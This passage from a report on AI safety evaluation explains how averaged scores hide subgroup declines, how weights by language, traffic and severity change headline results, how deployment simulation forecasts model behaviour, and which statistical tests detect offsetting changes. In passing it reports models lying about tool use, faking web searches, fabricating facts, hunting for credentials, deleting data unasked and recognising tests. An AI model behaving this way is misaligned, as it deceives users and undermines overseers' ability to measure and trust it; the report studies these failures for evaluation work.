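The post also shows that two groups can differ in question format as well as in the property they are named for. Across the benchmarks, map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold had dropped the answer options from nearly all of the sub-questions. A version that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. Format also affects scores without a scaffold. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, five models averaged 83.0% with multiple-choice questions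 and 99.2% when they answered the same questions in their own words. On a test of general knowledge, open answers lowered the score from 85.4% to 76.2%. A developer that changes the format of some tests between releases therefore needs to group results by format too, or the effect of the new format will look like a change in the model.

How people use the answers can also matter. Xu and Wu found that in the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction test score fell 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points under looser scoring, which forgives small differences in formatting. The upgrade might break software that reads the model's output automatically, even though a person reading the same answers might notice nothing.

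Many people also run quantized copies of a model, which store its internal numbers with less precision to save memory. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and precision, using six small models from four families. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. One quantized copy of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.3 points on a quality measure and lost 61.8 points on refusals.

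Kadadekar also paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and calculated each correlation separately for the six models. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is weak evidence because chance could produce the same result. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the six models would have mixed signs 97% of the time. All 36 pairings, if independent, would then be mixed about one time in three. Kadadekar treats the signs only as a first screen and relies mainly on individual compressed copies that refused less often. Those cases don't show a flat safety average, but they show that steady quality doesn't justify skipping safety tests on a compressed copy.

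### Losses that appear only where two splits cross

Splitting scores two ways at once can reveal a loss that neither split shows alone. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small open models to give less biased answers about gender, then measured how their answers about nine other attributes changed. They used questions from BBQ, half of which are ambiguous. In one ambiguous question, parents choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model is asked who is a good teacher. The right answer is that there is no way to know. The other half of the questions include enough information to answer them.

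Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose on every attribute when the researchers combined all the questions. Its average accuracy also rose on both kinds of question, by 3.7 points on the ambiguous ones and 11.4 on the clear ones. The table shows the combined results for five of the nine attributes.

| Llama 3.1 8B, change in accuracy (points) | All questions | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | +2.98 | −14.34 | +20.25 |
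| Sexual orientation | +3.60 | −5.63 | +12.55 |
| Disability | +2.57 | −3.98 | +9.13 |
| Age | +7.97 | +6.35 | +9.73 |
| Race or ethnicity | +7.51 | +11.55 | +3.49 |

Of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance, the model wrongly picked a person in 334 before the training and in 447 after it. This drop in accuracy was hidden in the average for ambiguous questions, partly because accuracy rose steeply on the gender questions. Without the gender questions, the average change across the other nine attributes is +0.3 points if each attribute counts equally and +3.0 points if each question does. The second figure is higher because BBQ has so many questions about race.

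A model that had only become more willing to name someone would do better on clear questions and worse on ambiguous ones. That could explain the results for appearance, but not those for age and race, which improved on both kinds of question. Paraschou and colleagues call their findings a case of Simpson's paradox. This report calls them offsetting changes, because the two kinds of question keep nearly equal shares and scores on one kind improved.

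Scores on ambiguous questions about appearance fell in all three models, by 11.0 points for Mistral 7B and 2.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the models may have learned its format as well as its content. One of the published p-values for Qwen is greater than 1, which is impossible, so the significance tests for that model need checking.

### Groups nobody named in advance

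Some affected groups won't be on anybody's list. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer search for such groups. Studies commonly find that image and text classifiers that are more accurate on the kind of data they learned from also tend to be more accurate on data from elsewhere. The researchers asked whether this holds for all of the new data or only on average.

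Their method, OODSelect, begins with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. It records which examples from a new source each model gets right. It then searches for a subset of a chosen size S in which the models that did best on familiar data do worst. Each example gets a number s between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts these numbers step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

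corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the subset) + λ(S − Σs)²

The first term is the correlation across models. The second is a penalty that keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strict the penalty is.

For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 images. In a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60. The overall correlation was still positive because accuracy on the remaining images varied far more from model to model and rose strongly with accuracy on familiar data. In the example closest to AI safety, 710 language models classified 52,823 online comments as toxic or harmless. The correlation was −0.3 or lower in a subset of 25,000 comments.

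In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. That range matches the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 describes a weak tendency among many models and doesn't mean that their ranking reversed.

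Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that had played no part in choosing the examples, and the reversals remained even when those models had a different architecture, so the subsets are not just flukes of the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. But the reversals did not appear in models that handle both images and text and had no special training for the task. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, since the data may have been in those models' training sets, or both sources may be equally unlike what the models were trained on. It is still unclear whether the method would find many such subsets for today's general-purpose models.

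Another difficulty is that OODSelect lists examples without describing what they have in common. For the X-rays, patient records gave some clues. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the images, but that difference is too small to define a group. For photographs in other data sets, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected ones apart, and the results were inconsistent. Without a description, a developer can't tell which of next month's requests belong to the group or calculate the group's share of the traffic.

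### Searching after the results are in

Anyone with results for individual prompts can put together a group that got worse. Suppose an unchanged model answers the same 1,000 prompts twice, and on the second run it fails 20 that it passed on the first. Those 20 prompts form a group whose pass rate fell from 100% to 0%.

Xu and Wu measured this problem. They drew one answer per item from each model and found 175 cases across the nine comparisons where the old model passed an item and the new one failed it. In the full set of 50 answers, only 87 of these cases showed a reliable decline, and in eight the new model was reliably better. The single answers also missed more than half of the 202 reliable declines.

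Using ready-made labels instead of hand-picked prompts reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Five yes-or-no labels, such as whether a prompt is in English or mentions a child, define 242 groups besides the full set, because each label can be yes, no or ignored. Comparing more groups makes a false alarm more likely.

The groups can be fixed in advance without correctly guessing which will change. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* registered five predictions about the direction of effects before data collection, and three turned out wrong. One was that scores on a truthfulness test would stay the same, which would have made the test a useful control, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.5 points. A list limited to the groups expected to change would have left that test out.

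Later searches are still worth doing if the developer labels them as searches and checks the results on new data. The author found the effect of question format by accident while trying to explain the drop under map-reduce. The author then wrote down 18 conditions under which this explanation would fail, and tested them in a separate experiment. The explanation passed 15 of these checks fully and three in part.

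Which data to hold back depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues held back some of their models, which supports the claim that the same images will cause problems for other models. To claim that future patients will have the same problem, they would also have needed to hold back images. Kadadekar built a screening score from changes in how models word their refusals, and it flagged all ten of the compressed copies that had lost refusals with little or no loss of quality. Kadadekar repeated the calculation with one copy left out each time, but had chosen the features and cutoffs using the full set, so the score still needs testing on other models.

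### What existing tests allow

A list of groups is of little use without test prompts for them. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, and 165 of them test only in English. A developer that relies on one of these will miss a decline in Arabic, however finely it splits the results by harm category. Solanke recommends checking which languages a set of tests covers before using it to support claims about deployment. Developers can also write their own tests, as Anthropic did for its seven languages.

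Combining benchmarks to fill the gaps can also mix different measures under the same label. Solanke found that some refusal rates count refusals of harmful requests, which are desirable, while others count refusals of harmless ones. A "safety score" can measure how well a model keeps forbidden information secret in one benchmark and how safe its medical answers are in another. If the English rate came from one benchmark and the Hindi rate from another, the gap between them might have nothing to do with language.

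*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares languages more directly. Five models judged whether texts in up to 18 languages were safe. They were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe texts that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.75 and 0.77 for replies in every language. On another, based on the rules of different countries, it scored 0.76 in English and 0.55 in both Hindi and Arabic. So whether a split by language reveals a gap can depend on what the prompts are about.

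These scores measure how well a model judges other texts, which may differ from how safely it answers. Ma and colleagues also found that, under one type of attack, Grok 4.1 Fast answered safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese.

Both results are gaps at one point in time, not changes between versions. If a developer gives the same prompts to an old and a new version, the Arabic and English prompts don't need to be equally hard, because the developer compares each language's rate with the earlier rate for that language.

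## Choosing the weights behind the headline score

Once a developer has a rate for every language under both models, it still has to decide how much weight to give each language. In the invented example, this choice determines whether the new model looks better, worse or unchanged. The table applies four sets of weights to case B, where every language got worse while traffic shifted towards English, and to case A, where English improved and the other two languages got worse.

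| Weights (invented data) | English / Hindi / Arabic | Change in case B | Change in case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own traffic | actual shares | 0 | 0 |
| Old shares | 70 / 20 / 10 | −0.93 | 0 |
| Case B's new shares | 80 / 14 / 6 | −0.74 | +0.28 |
| Equal weight per language | 33.3 each | −1.80 | −1.17 |

In case B, the score declines under every fixed set of weights, and the choice of weights affects only the size of the decline. In case A, the choice also affects the direction of the change. Someone could make the model look good by giving English 80% of the weight, or bad by weighting the languages equally, and the arithmetic would be correct either way.

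### What each weighting measures

Weighting each model's subgroup scores by its own traffic gives the share of harmful requests that the product handled safely in each period. This is the right score for estimating how much harmful help people received, but a change in traffic can alter it as much as a change in the model can.

Weighting by the old shares shows how the new model would have done on the requests that the old model received. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to use weights like these, since the new traffic doesn't exist yet. Weighting by the new shares compares both models on today's requests, which shows whether current users are better off than they would be with the old model. For this comparison, the developer has to keep the old model running and give it the new requests.

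With equal weights, the score is the average across languages, regardless of how many people use each one. With the old traffic, each Arabic request counts as much as seven English ones. A developer might want this if it has promised the same level of safety in every language. But the result depends on how the languages are listed. If the developer split Arabic into two dialects with the same drop, Arabic would have half of the total weight, and the change in case B would be −2.2 instead of −1.8. A test set with the same number of prompts in each language uses equal weights by default.

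In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) illustrates the difference with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average over the walk is 6.8 metres. A person who accepts an average of at most 6 metres would trust the bridge based on the first figure and reject it based on the second. Gans argues that benchmark averages understate the errors users meet, because more of their questions fall into the wide gaps between the things a model knows. In the language example, weighting by traffic raises the score instead, because most requests are in English, where the model does best. The old model scores 94.9% by traffic and 91.7% with equal weights.

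### Standardization in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have the same problem with death rates. A region with many retirees has more deaths per 100,000 people than a region of young families, even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. Direct standardization removes the effect of age. The New Mexico Department of Health describes it as an average of the death rates observed at each age, weighted by each age group's share of a standard population. Applied to languages, the method replaces the actual shares in the headline formula with standard ones, which gives a fixed-weight score. The old, new and equal shares are three possible standards. A standardized rate is an index for making comparisons and doesn't give the number of deaths in any real region. Similarly, the 93.97% that the new model scores in case B with the old shares doesn't describe what its users got.

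Starting with the 1999 data, the US government switched the standard population for its death rates from that of 1940 to that of 2000, which has a larger share of old people. The switch lowered the ratio of Black to white death rates from 1.6 to 1.4 without any change in people's risk of dying, because the gap is smaller among older people. The CDC, the US public health agency, told readers not to compare the 1999 rates with earlier ones unless both used the same standard. It added that a new standard typically makes little difference to a trend, but can matter when the rates at different ages follow different patterns, as the subgroups do in Case A.

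A developer whose traffic has moved far from its standard can adopt a new standard, as long as it also recalculates earlier models' scores. This requires those models' rates in every group, so the developer should keep those rates.

Weights for harm categories can matter more than weights for languages, because some kinds of request are far more common than others. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of queries in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

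| Category | Test requests not refused | Share of WildChat queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column differs from the published one in two rows. Yu and colleagues report about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which are the results if the prevalences of the two categories are swapped. The highest failure rate is about nine times the lowest, but with the prevalences they list, the highest number of expected failures is about 800 times the lowest. The average refusal rate is 89.6% if the four categories are weighted equally and 84.6% if they are weighted by traffic. Both the published calculation and the corrected one assume that the model refuses real requests as often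 as test requests, which may be harder or easier.

### Setting a price on different errors

Under traffic weights, a crude joke and instructions for a weapon each count as one failure. Most safety tests count failures the same way. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify the degrees with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as approximate.

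A severity weight is the number of minor failures someone would accept to avoid one serious failure. Counting all failures equally sets that number at one. Data from real traffic show that the choice of weights can greatly affect the headline score. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) lists how often ChatGPT's replies broke OpenAI's rules on nine kinds of content. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the unweighted total fell by 3%, from 232.9 to 225.0 violations per 100,000 replies. Hateful content fell from 38.0 to 17.8, while sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

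If a sexual violation counts half as much as any other, the total falls by 12%. If it counts double, the total rises by 10%. The two models tie when one sexual violation counts as about 1.2 others, so a small disagreement about severity is enough to change which model scores better. These totals count a reply that breaks two rules twice. Each model also answered its own users, so part of the change may come from what people asked.

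Yu and colleagues state their weights in a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health. Experts assigned weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to the four levels of a clinical scale, so one case at the top level counts as much as ten at the second-lowest. Their estimate of each product's burden also scales with the estimated number of American teenagers who use it. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the standard for a good answer equally often, in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The ratio could therefore help a health official decide where to act first, but it wouldn't help a parent choose a chatbot.

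Publishing each severity level separately lets readers choose their own weights. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol had 73 flags at that level and Astra had 34, and neither model reached level 4. The share of tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 was 19.46% for Sol and 13.62% for Astra. Any weights that treat levels 1 and 2 alike would therefore favor Astra, but weights based on the type of behavior might not, because Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

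Some scores also combine harmful answers with unnecessary refusals. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how training examples affect models, averages nine benchmarks into an "aggregate safety score". The benchmarks include tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around the rules and answers harmless requests. Each has a ninth of the weight, so losing a point on a test of harmful requests and gaining a point on a test of harmless ones leaves the score unchanged.

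Giving each test equal weight can imply an odd trade-off between harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, one that nobody chose. Suppose, in another invented case, that 1% of a product's requests are harmful and that its score is the plain average of the harmless response rate and the share of harmless requests it answers. In 100,000 requests, one point of the harmless response rate is 10 harmful answers, while one point of the other measure is 990 refusals. One harmful answer therefore counts as much as 99 unnecessary refusals. That may be too few refusals if the answer helps with a weapon and too many if it helps with an insult.

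*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) handles this better in its three-part score for AI systems that grade other models' answers. It describes the default weights as a prior judgement of how serious each failure is. It suggests replacing them with weights fitted to real consequences, such as errors that experts find, and then checking the fit on graders and policies left out of the fitting. It also reports the three parts separately, so readers who judge the failures differently can apply their own weights without repeating the tests.

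OpenAI's card for Astra plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, rather than combining them into one score. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, so no weighting of the two could reverse the comparison.

Separate scores can still combine different behaviors. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that a test which records only "refused" or "answered" can't show whether a model was safe, overcautious, incapable or confused about its instructions. In Reynolds's small pilot, 46 of 54 outputs complied with policy but only 36 fully completed the task, so at least ten complied without fully completing it.

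### Weights from real conversations

A developer doesn't need to set traffic shares by hand if it tests the new model on a random sample of real conversations, because each language and topic then appears about as often as it does in the traffic. OpenAI calls its version of this method "deployment simulation" and used it for the GPT-5.6 forecasts. Williams and colleagues tested it on four earlier releases.

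The method starts with a random sample of users' messages to the current model. The researchers cut off each conversation after that message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit then looks for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the list. The researchers finalize the instructions for a grader, another AI model that labels every new reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels real traffic, which shows how far off the forecast was.

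The forecast is therefore a fixed-weight score that uses the old shares (the second row of the first table). It controls for more than a split by language could, because the new model receives the same wording and earlier messages as the old one.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories: 11 kinds of disallowed content and nine kinds of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users about the results of a search. The sample left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Its weights therefore reflect only part of OpenAI's traffic.

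The researchers compared deployment simulation with the challenging prompts, OpenAI's set of cases that earlier models had handled badly, which covers nine of the categories. Across the three upgrades, 13 of the rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe, so the prompts predicted no direction. Deployment simulation's one miss was sexual content under GPT-5.2, which rose when it had predicted a fall. Over all 27 changes, deployment simulation got 20 directions right and the challenging prompts got 16.

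The size of a change was harder to predict than its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 cases where 10 occur. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
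| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that this behavior would almost disappear, but it more than tripled and ended up 21 times as common as predicted.

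The first of the researchers' three preregistered hypotheses was that the forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. It failed, because the forecasts did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it had made the actual counts. On this score, the success on lying about tools and the failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall. The forecasts did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold and in three of the nine that changed less. They were therefore most useful for large changes, which matter most to a decision about release.

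The second hypothesis, that the forecasts would beat estimates based on the challenging prompts, narrowly passed its test (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the competing estimates after seeing the outcomes. The audit found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's traffic, in line with the third hypothesis. The team made the forecasts in April, after the March release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. A set made before the release did no better on the first hypothesis.

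Real conversations have another advantage over written tests, because models often recognize a test and may behave differently in one. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and nearly all the conventional tests as tests.

### Errors that cancel in a forecast

A forecast can miss because people's conversations have changed or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Let F be the forecast from the old conversations, S the simulated rate on the new ones and A the actual rate. Then

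F/A = (F/S) × (S/A)

F/S is the error from the change in conversations, and S/A is the error from the simulated environment. If the old conversations made the forecast 1.5 times too high and the simulated environment made it 1.5 times too low, the forecast would be right by luck. Williams and colleagues found that the two errors can partly cancel. So an accurate forecast for one release is weak evidence that the method will work for the next.

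The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since addressed it. Tools are a more lasting problem, because the result of a web search or file edit depends on things outside the conversation. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model simulated the tools. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the model simulating the tools was given access to the original session, the code and past tool results, this rose to 49.5%, which is about chance.

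In case B, the change in conversations alone would produce a modest error. The old shares give a forecast that the new model will help with 6.03% of harmful requests, which is 1.18 times the real figure of 5.10%.

The old shares also depend on which weeks the developer samples. Williams and colleagues found that the median category's weekly rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. The categories that varied most differed more between models than within a deployment. OpenAI sometimes changed the system prompt and other settings during a deployment, so shifts in traffic explain only some of the variation within it. A developer who compared one week from each model could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the upgrade. The researchers had sampled from long periods to average out seasonal changes, and now think that the most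 recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### A public standard

Outside researchers can't see a company's traffic, but they can use WildChat as a common standard population. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent traffic. Comparing two models' WildChat results in a given category correctly identified the better model 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

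WildChat's weights are out of date because few of its conversations involve a model working through a long task with tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note that about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and that 3% consisted only of a greeting. In the six categories most closely tied to long tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. An outsider could use WildChat to estimate how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but not how often a coding agent lies about its tools.

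Sheahan and Carroll also found a case where the choice of prompts hardly mattered. They ranked models from several companies by how often a judge saw any problem in their replies to WildChat conversations. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehavior in invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Perhaps some models are better behaved everywhere, in which case most weights would give the same order. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less reassuring explanation, that Petri's overall score also mostly reflects common, fairly ordinary failures, so rare and serious ones have little influence on either ranking.

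### What fixed weights miss

Rare failures may not appear in a sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this with weights, but that works only if the developer can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

A score with weights fixed from past traffic gives new uses almost no influence. If a model gains the ability to book travel or control a computer, for example, last month's conversations will contain few requests for it. New tools, world events and the school year can also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, and warn against assuming that they would stay accurate after a large increase in what models can do.

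A harder problem is that a new model can change what people ask. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 requests are for help with a certain fraud, and the old model helps with 10 of them. The new model helps twice as often, so a forecast from old conversations gives 20. But once people hear about this, fraud requests rise to 300 in every 100,000, and the new model helps with 60. The fixed-weight score includes only 10 of the 50 extra failures and treats the other 40 as a change in traffic, although the model caused that change too. Replaying single replies also leaves out later turns, when a user who got one answer asks for more. Early experiments with several simulated turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates.

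A comparison based on each model's own traffic would include all 50. It would also include the effect of anything else that changed how often users asked for help with the fraud, such as a news report about it or a rival chatbot starting to refuse those requests.

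## Telling real group changes from noise

A developer has to estimate each group's change from a limited number of prompts. In case A, the Arabic score fell from 86% to 83%. On 100 Arabic prompts, that would mean 17 failures instead of 14, and the same model's results could easily differ by that much between two samples of 100 prompts.

### The same prompts for both models

The number of prompts needed depends on two conventions. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. A test with 80% power detects a real change of a chosen size 80% of the time. The formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for the number of prompts comes down to

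n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the change to detect, 1.96 and 0.84 stand for the 5% level and the 80% power, and V is the variance of the difference between the models on a single prompt.

If the two models answer different prompts, V is 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.26, and the developer needs about 2,280 Arabic prompts for each model. If both models answer the same prompts, V is roughly the share of prompts where the outcome changes, because prompts on which the models agree add almost nothing to it. If 5% of the prompts go from safe to unsafe and 2% go the other way, V is about 0.07 and 610 prompts are enough. The developer needs more prompts if the models agree less. With the same net loss but 20% of outcomes changing, the number rises to about 1,740.

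McNemar's test suits paired yes-or-no results like these. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses it to compare two models word by word. The test excludes every prompt on which the models agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. With 1,000 Arabic prompts, 50 losses and 20 gains, the p-value is about 0.0004, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if losses and gains were equally likely. The 95% interval for the change runs from −4.6 to −1.4 points. Someone with only the two totals who treated them as separate samples would get an interval from −6.2 to +0.2 and couldn't rule out zero change.

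Miller separates the run-to-run variation in a model's answers from lasting differences between the models. Averaging K answers per prompt divides the run-to-run variation by K but doesn't change the lasting differences. Suppose an unchanged model's answers would switch between safe and unsafe on 4% of the Arabic prompts. With four answers per prompt from each model, V falls from 0.07 to about 0.04, and 350 prompts are enough. That takes 1,400 answers per model instead of 610, so repeating prompts makes most sense when good Arabic prompts are scarcer than computing time. The four answers to a prompt still count as one observation. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much answers vary, because the developer would be testing a model that behaves differently.

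Translated prompts can make a pooled result look more precise than it is. If the Hindi and Arabic prompts are translations of the English ones, a model that fails on a topic in one language will often fail on it in the others. When Miller corrected for this on a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, became 1.88 times as large. An interval for Arabic alone doesn't need this correction, because each original prompt appears only once in Arabic.

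No formula of this kind corrects for a biased choice of conversations. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this with a data set of chatbot responses rated by people. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others. Larger samples did not reduce the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A developer that grades mainly the Arabic conversations users complained about would have the same problem.

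### Precision in smaller groups

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports an interval of ±0.16 points for one pooled safety rate. If the prompts were split equally among seven languages, the interval for each language would be √7 times as wide, or about ±0.42 points. If they were split equally among 112 combinations of language and policy area, the interval for each combination would be √112 times as wide, or about ±1.7 points. These figures assume that prompts are independent and that rates are similar across groups. The groups with the lowest rates would have wider intervals, since a rate of 86% takes about three times as many prompts to measure as precisely as a rate of 96%.

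When two models are tested on separate prompts, the interval for the change between them is wider by a further factor of √2, which makes it about ±2.4 points for each of the 112 cells. The developer would notice a quarter-point shift in the pooled score but could miss a two-point drop in one cell.

### Testing for changes under a flat average

Suppose the developer gives both models in case A the same 10,000 prompts, divided in proportion to traffic.

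| Invented test, case A | Prompts | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Change (points) | Standard error | (Change / error)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 133 | 77 | +0.8 | 0.21 | 15.0 |
| Hindi | 2,000 | 37 | 63 | −1.3 | 0.50 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | −3.0 | 0.83 | 13.0 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **190** | **190** | **0** | **0.19** | **0** |

McNemar's test on the bottom row gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible, because gains and losses are equal. This result is correct for the total, but the test doesn't measure whether the scores for individual languages changed.

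A joint test asks whether the changes in all the languages could be zero. With d for a language's change and s for its standard error, the statistic is

Q = Σ(d/s)²

If nothing changed, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per language, and for three languages it exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. Here Q is 15.0 + 6.8 + 13.0 = 34.8, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. Adding the squares assumes that the languages' errors are independent. If the prompts are translations of one another, the errors are correlated, and the test needs a version that allows for this.

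The joint test would also reject if all three languages had improved. To show that some groups got better while others got worse, a developer can use a test that Gail and Simon published in 1985 for medical trials. It adds up the squares separately for gains and losses and takes the smaller sum, so that a high value requires good evidence in both directions. In case A the gains give 15.0 and the losses 19.8, so the statistic G is 15.0. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the p-value for any number of groups. With three groups, it is

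p = ½ P(χ²₁ > G) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > G)

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-squared variables with one and two degrees of freedom. This gives about 0.0002, strong evidence of opposite changes. A developer that only wants to know whether any language got worse can use the sum for the losses alone, with slightly different weights in the formula, and gets about 0.00005.

Both tests need a lot of data. With a tenth of the prompts and the same percentages, the joint test gives p = 0.32 and the Gail-Simon test p = 0.23.

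The textbook chapter *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes* describes a breast cancer trial that compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus tamoxifen. In three of four groups, women were more likely to be disease-free after three years if they had taken tamoxifen. The reverse was true in the fourth group, women under 50 with few progesterone receptors. A test of whether the effect was the same in all four groups gave p = 0.01, but the Gail-Simon test, which checks whether the effect changes direction between groups, gave p = 0.088. The trial therefore provided good evidence that the benefit varied, but weak evidence that tamoxifen made any group worse off.

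In *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996) calculated how often the Gail-Simon test misses real opposite effects. In a trial with ten equal groups, just large enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time, suppose two groups have an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. The test detects this at most 35% of the time. In simulations of six patterns with opposite effects, it detected them in between 4% and 76% of trials, and did best when the effects were large in both directions. A high p-value from this test is therefore poor evidence that no group got worse, and the interval for each group is more informative. Boos and colleagues proposed a different measure, the spread of the group effects divided by the average effect, but it breaks down when the average is close to zero, as it is when the headline score is flat.

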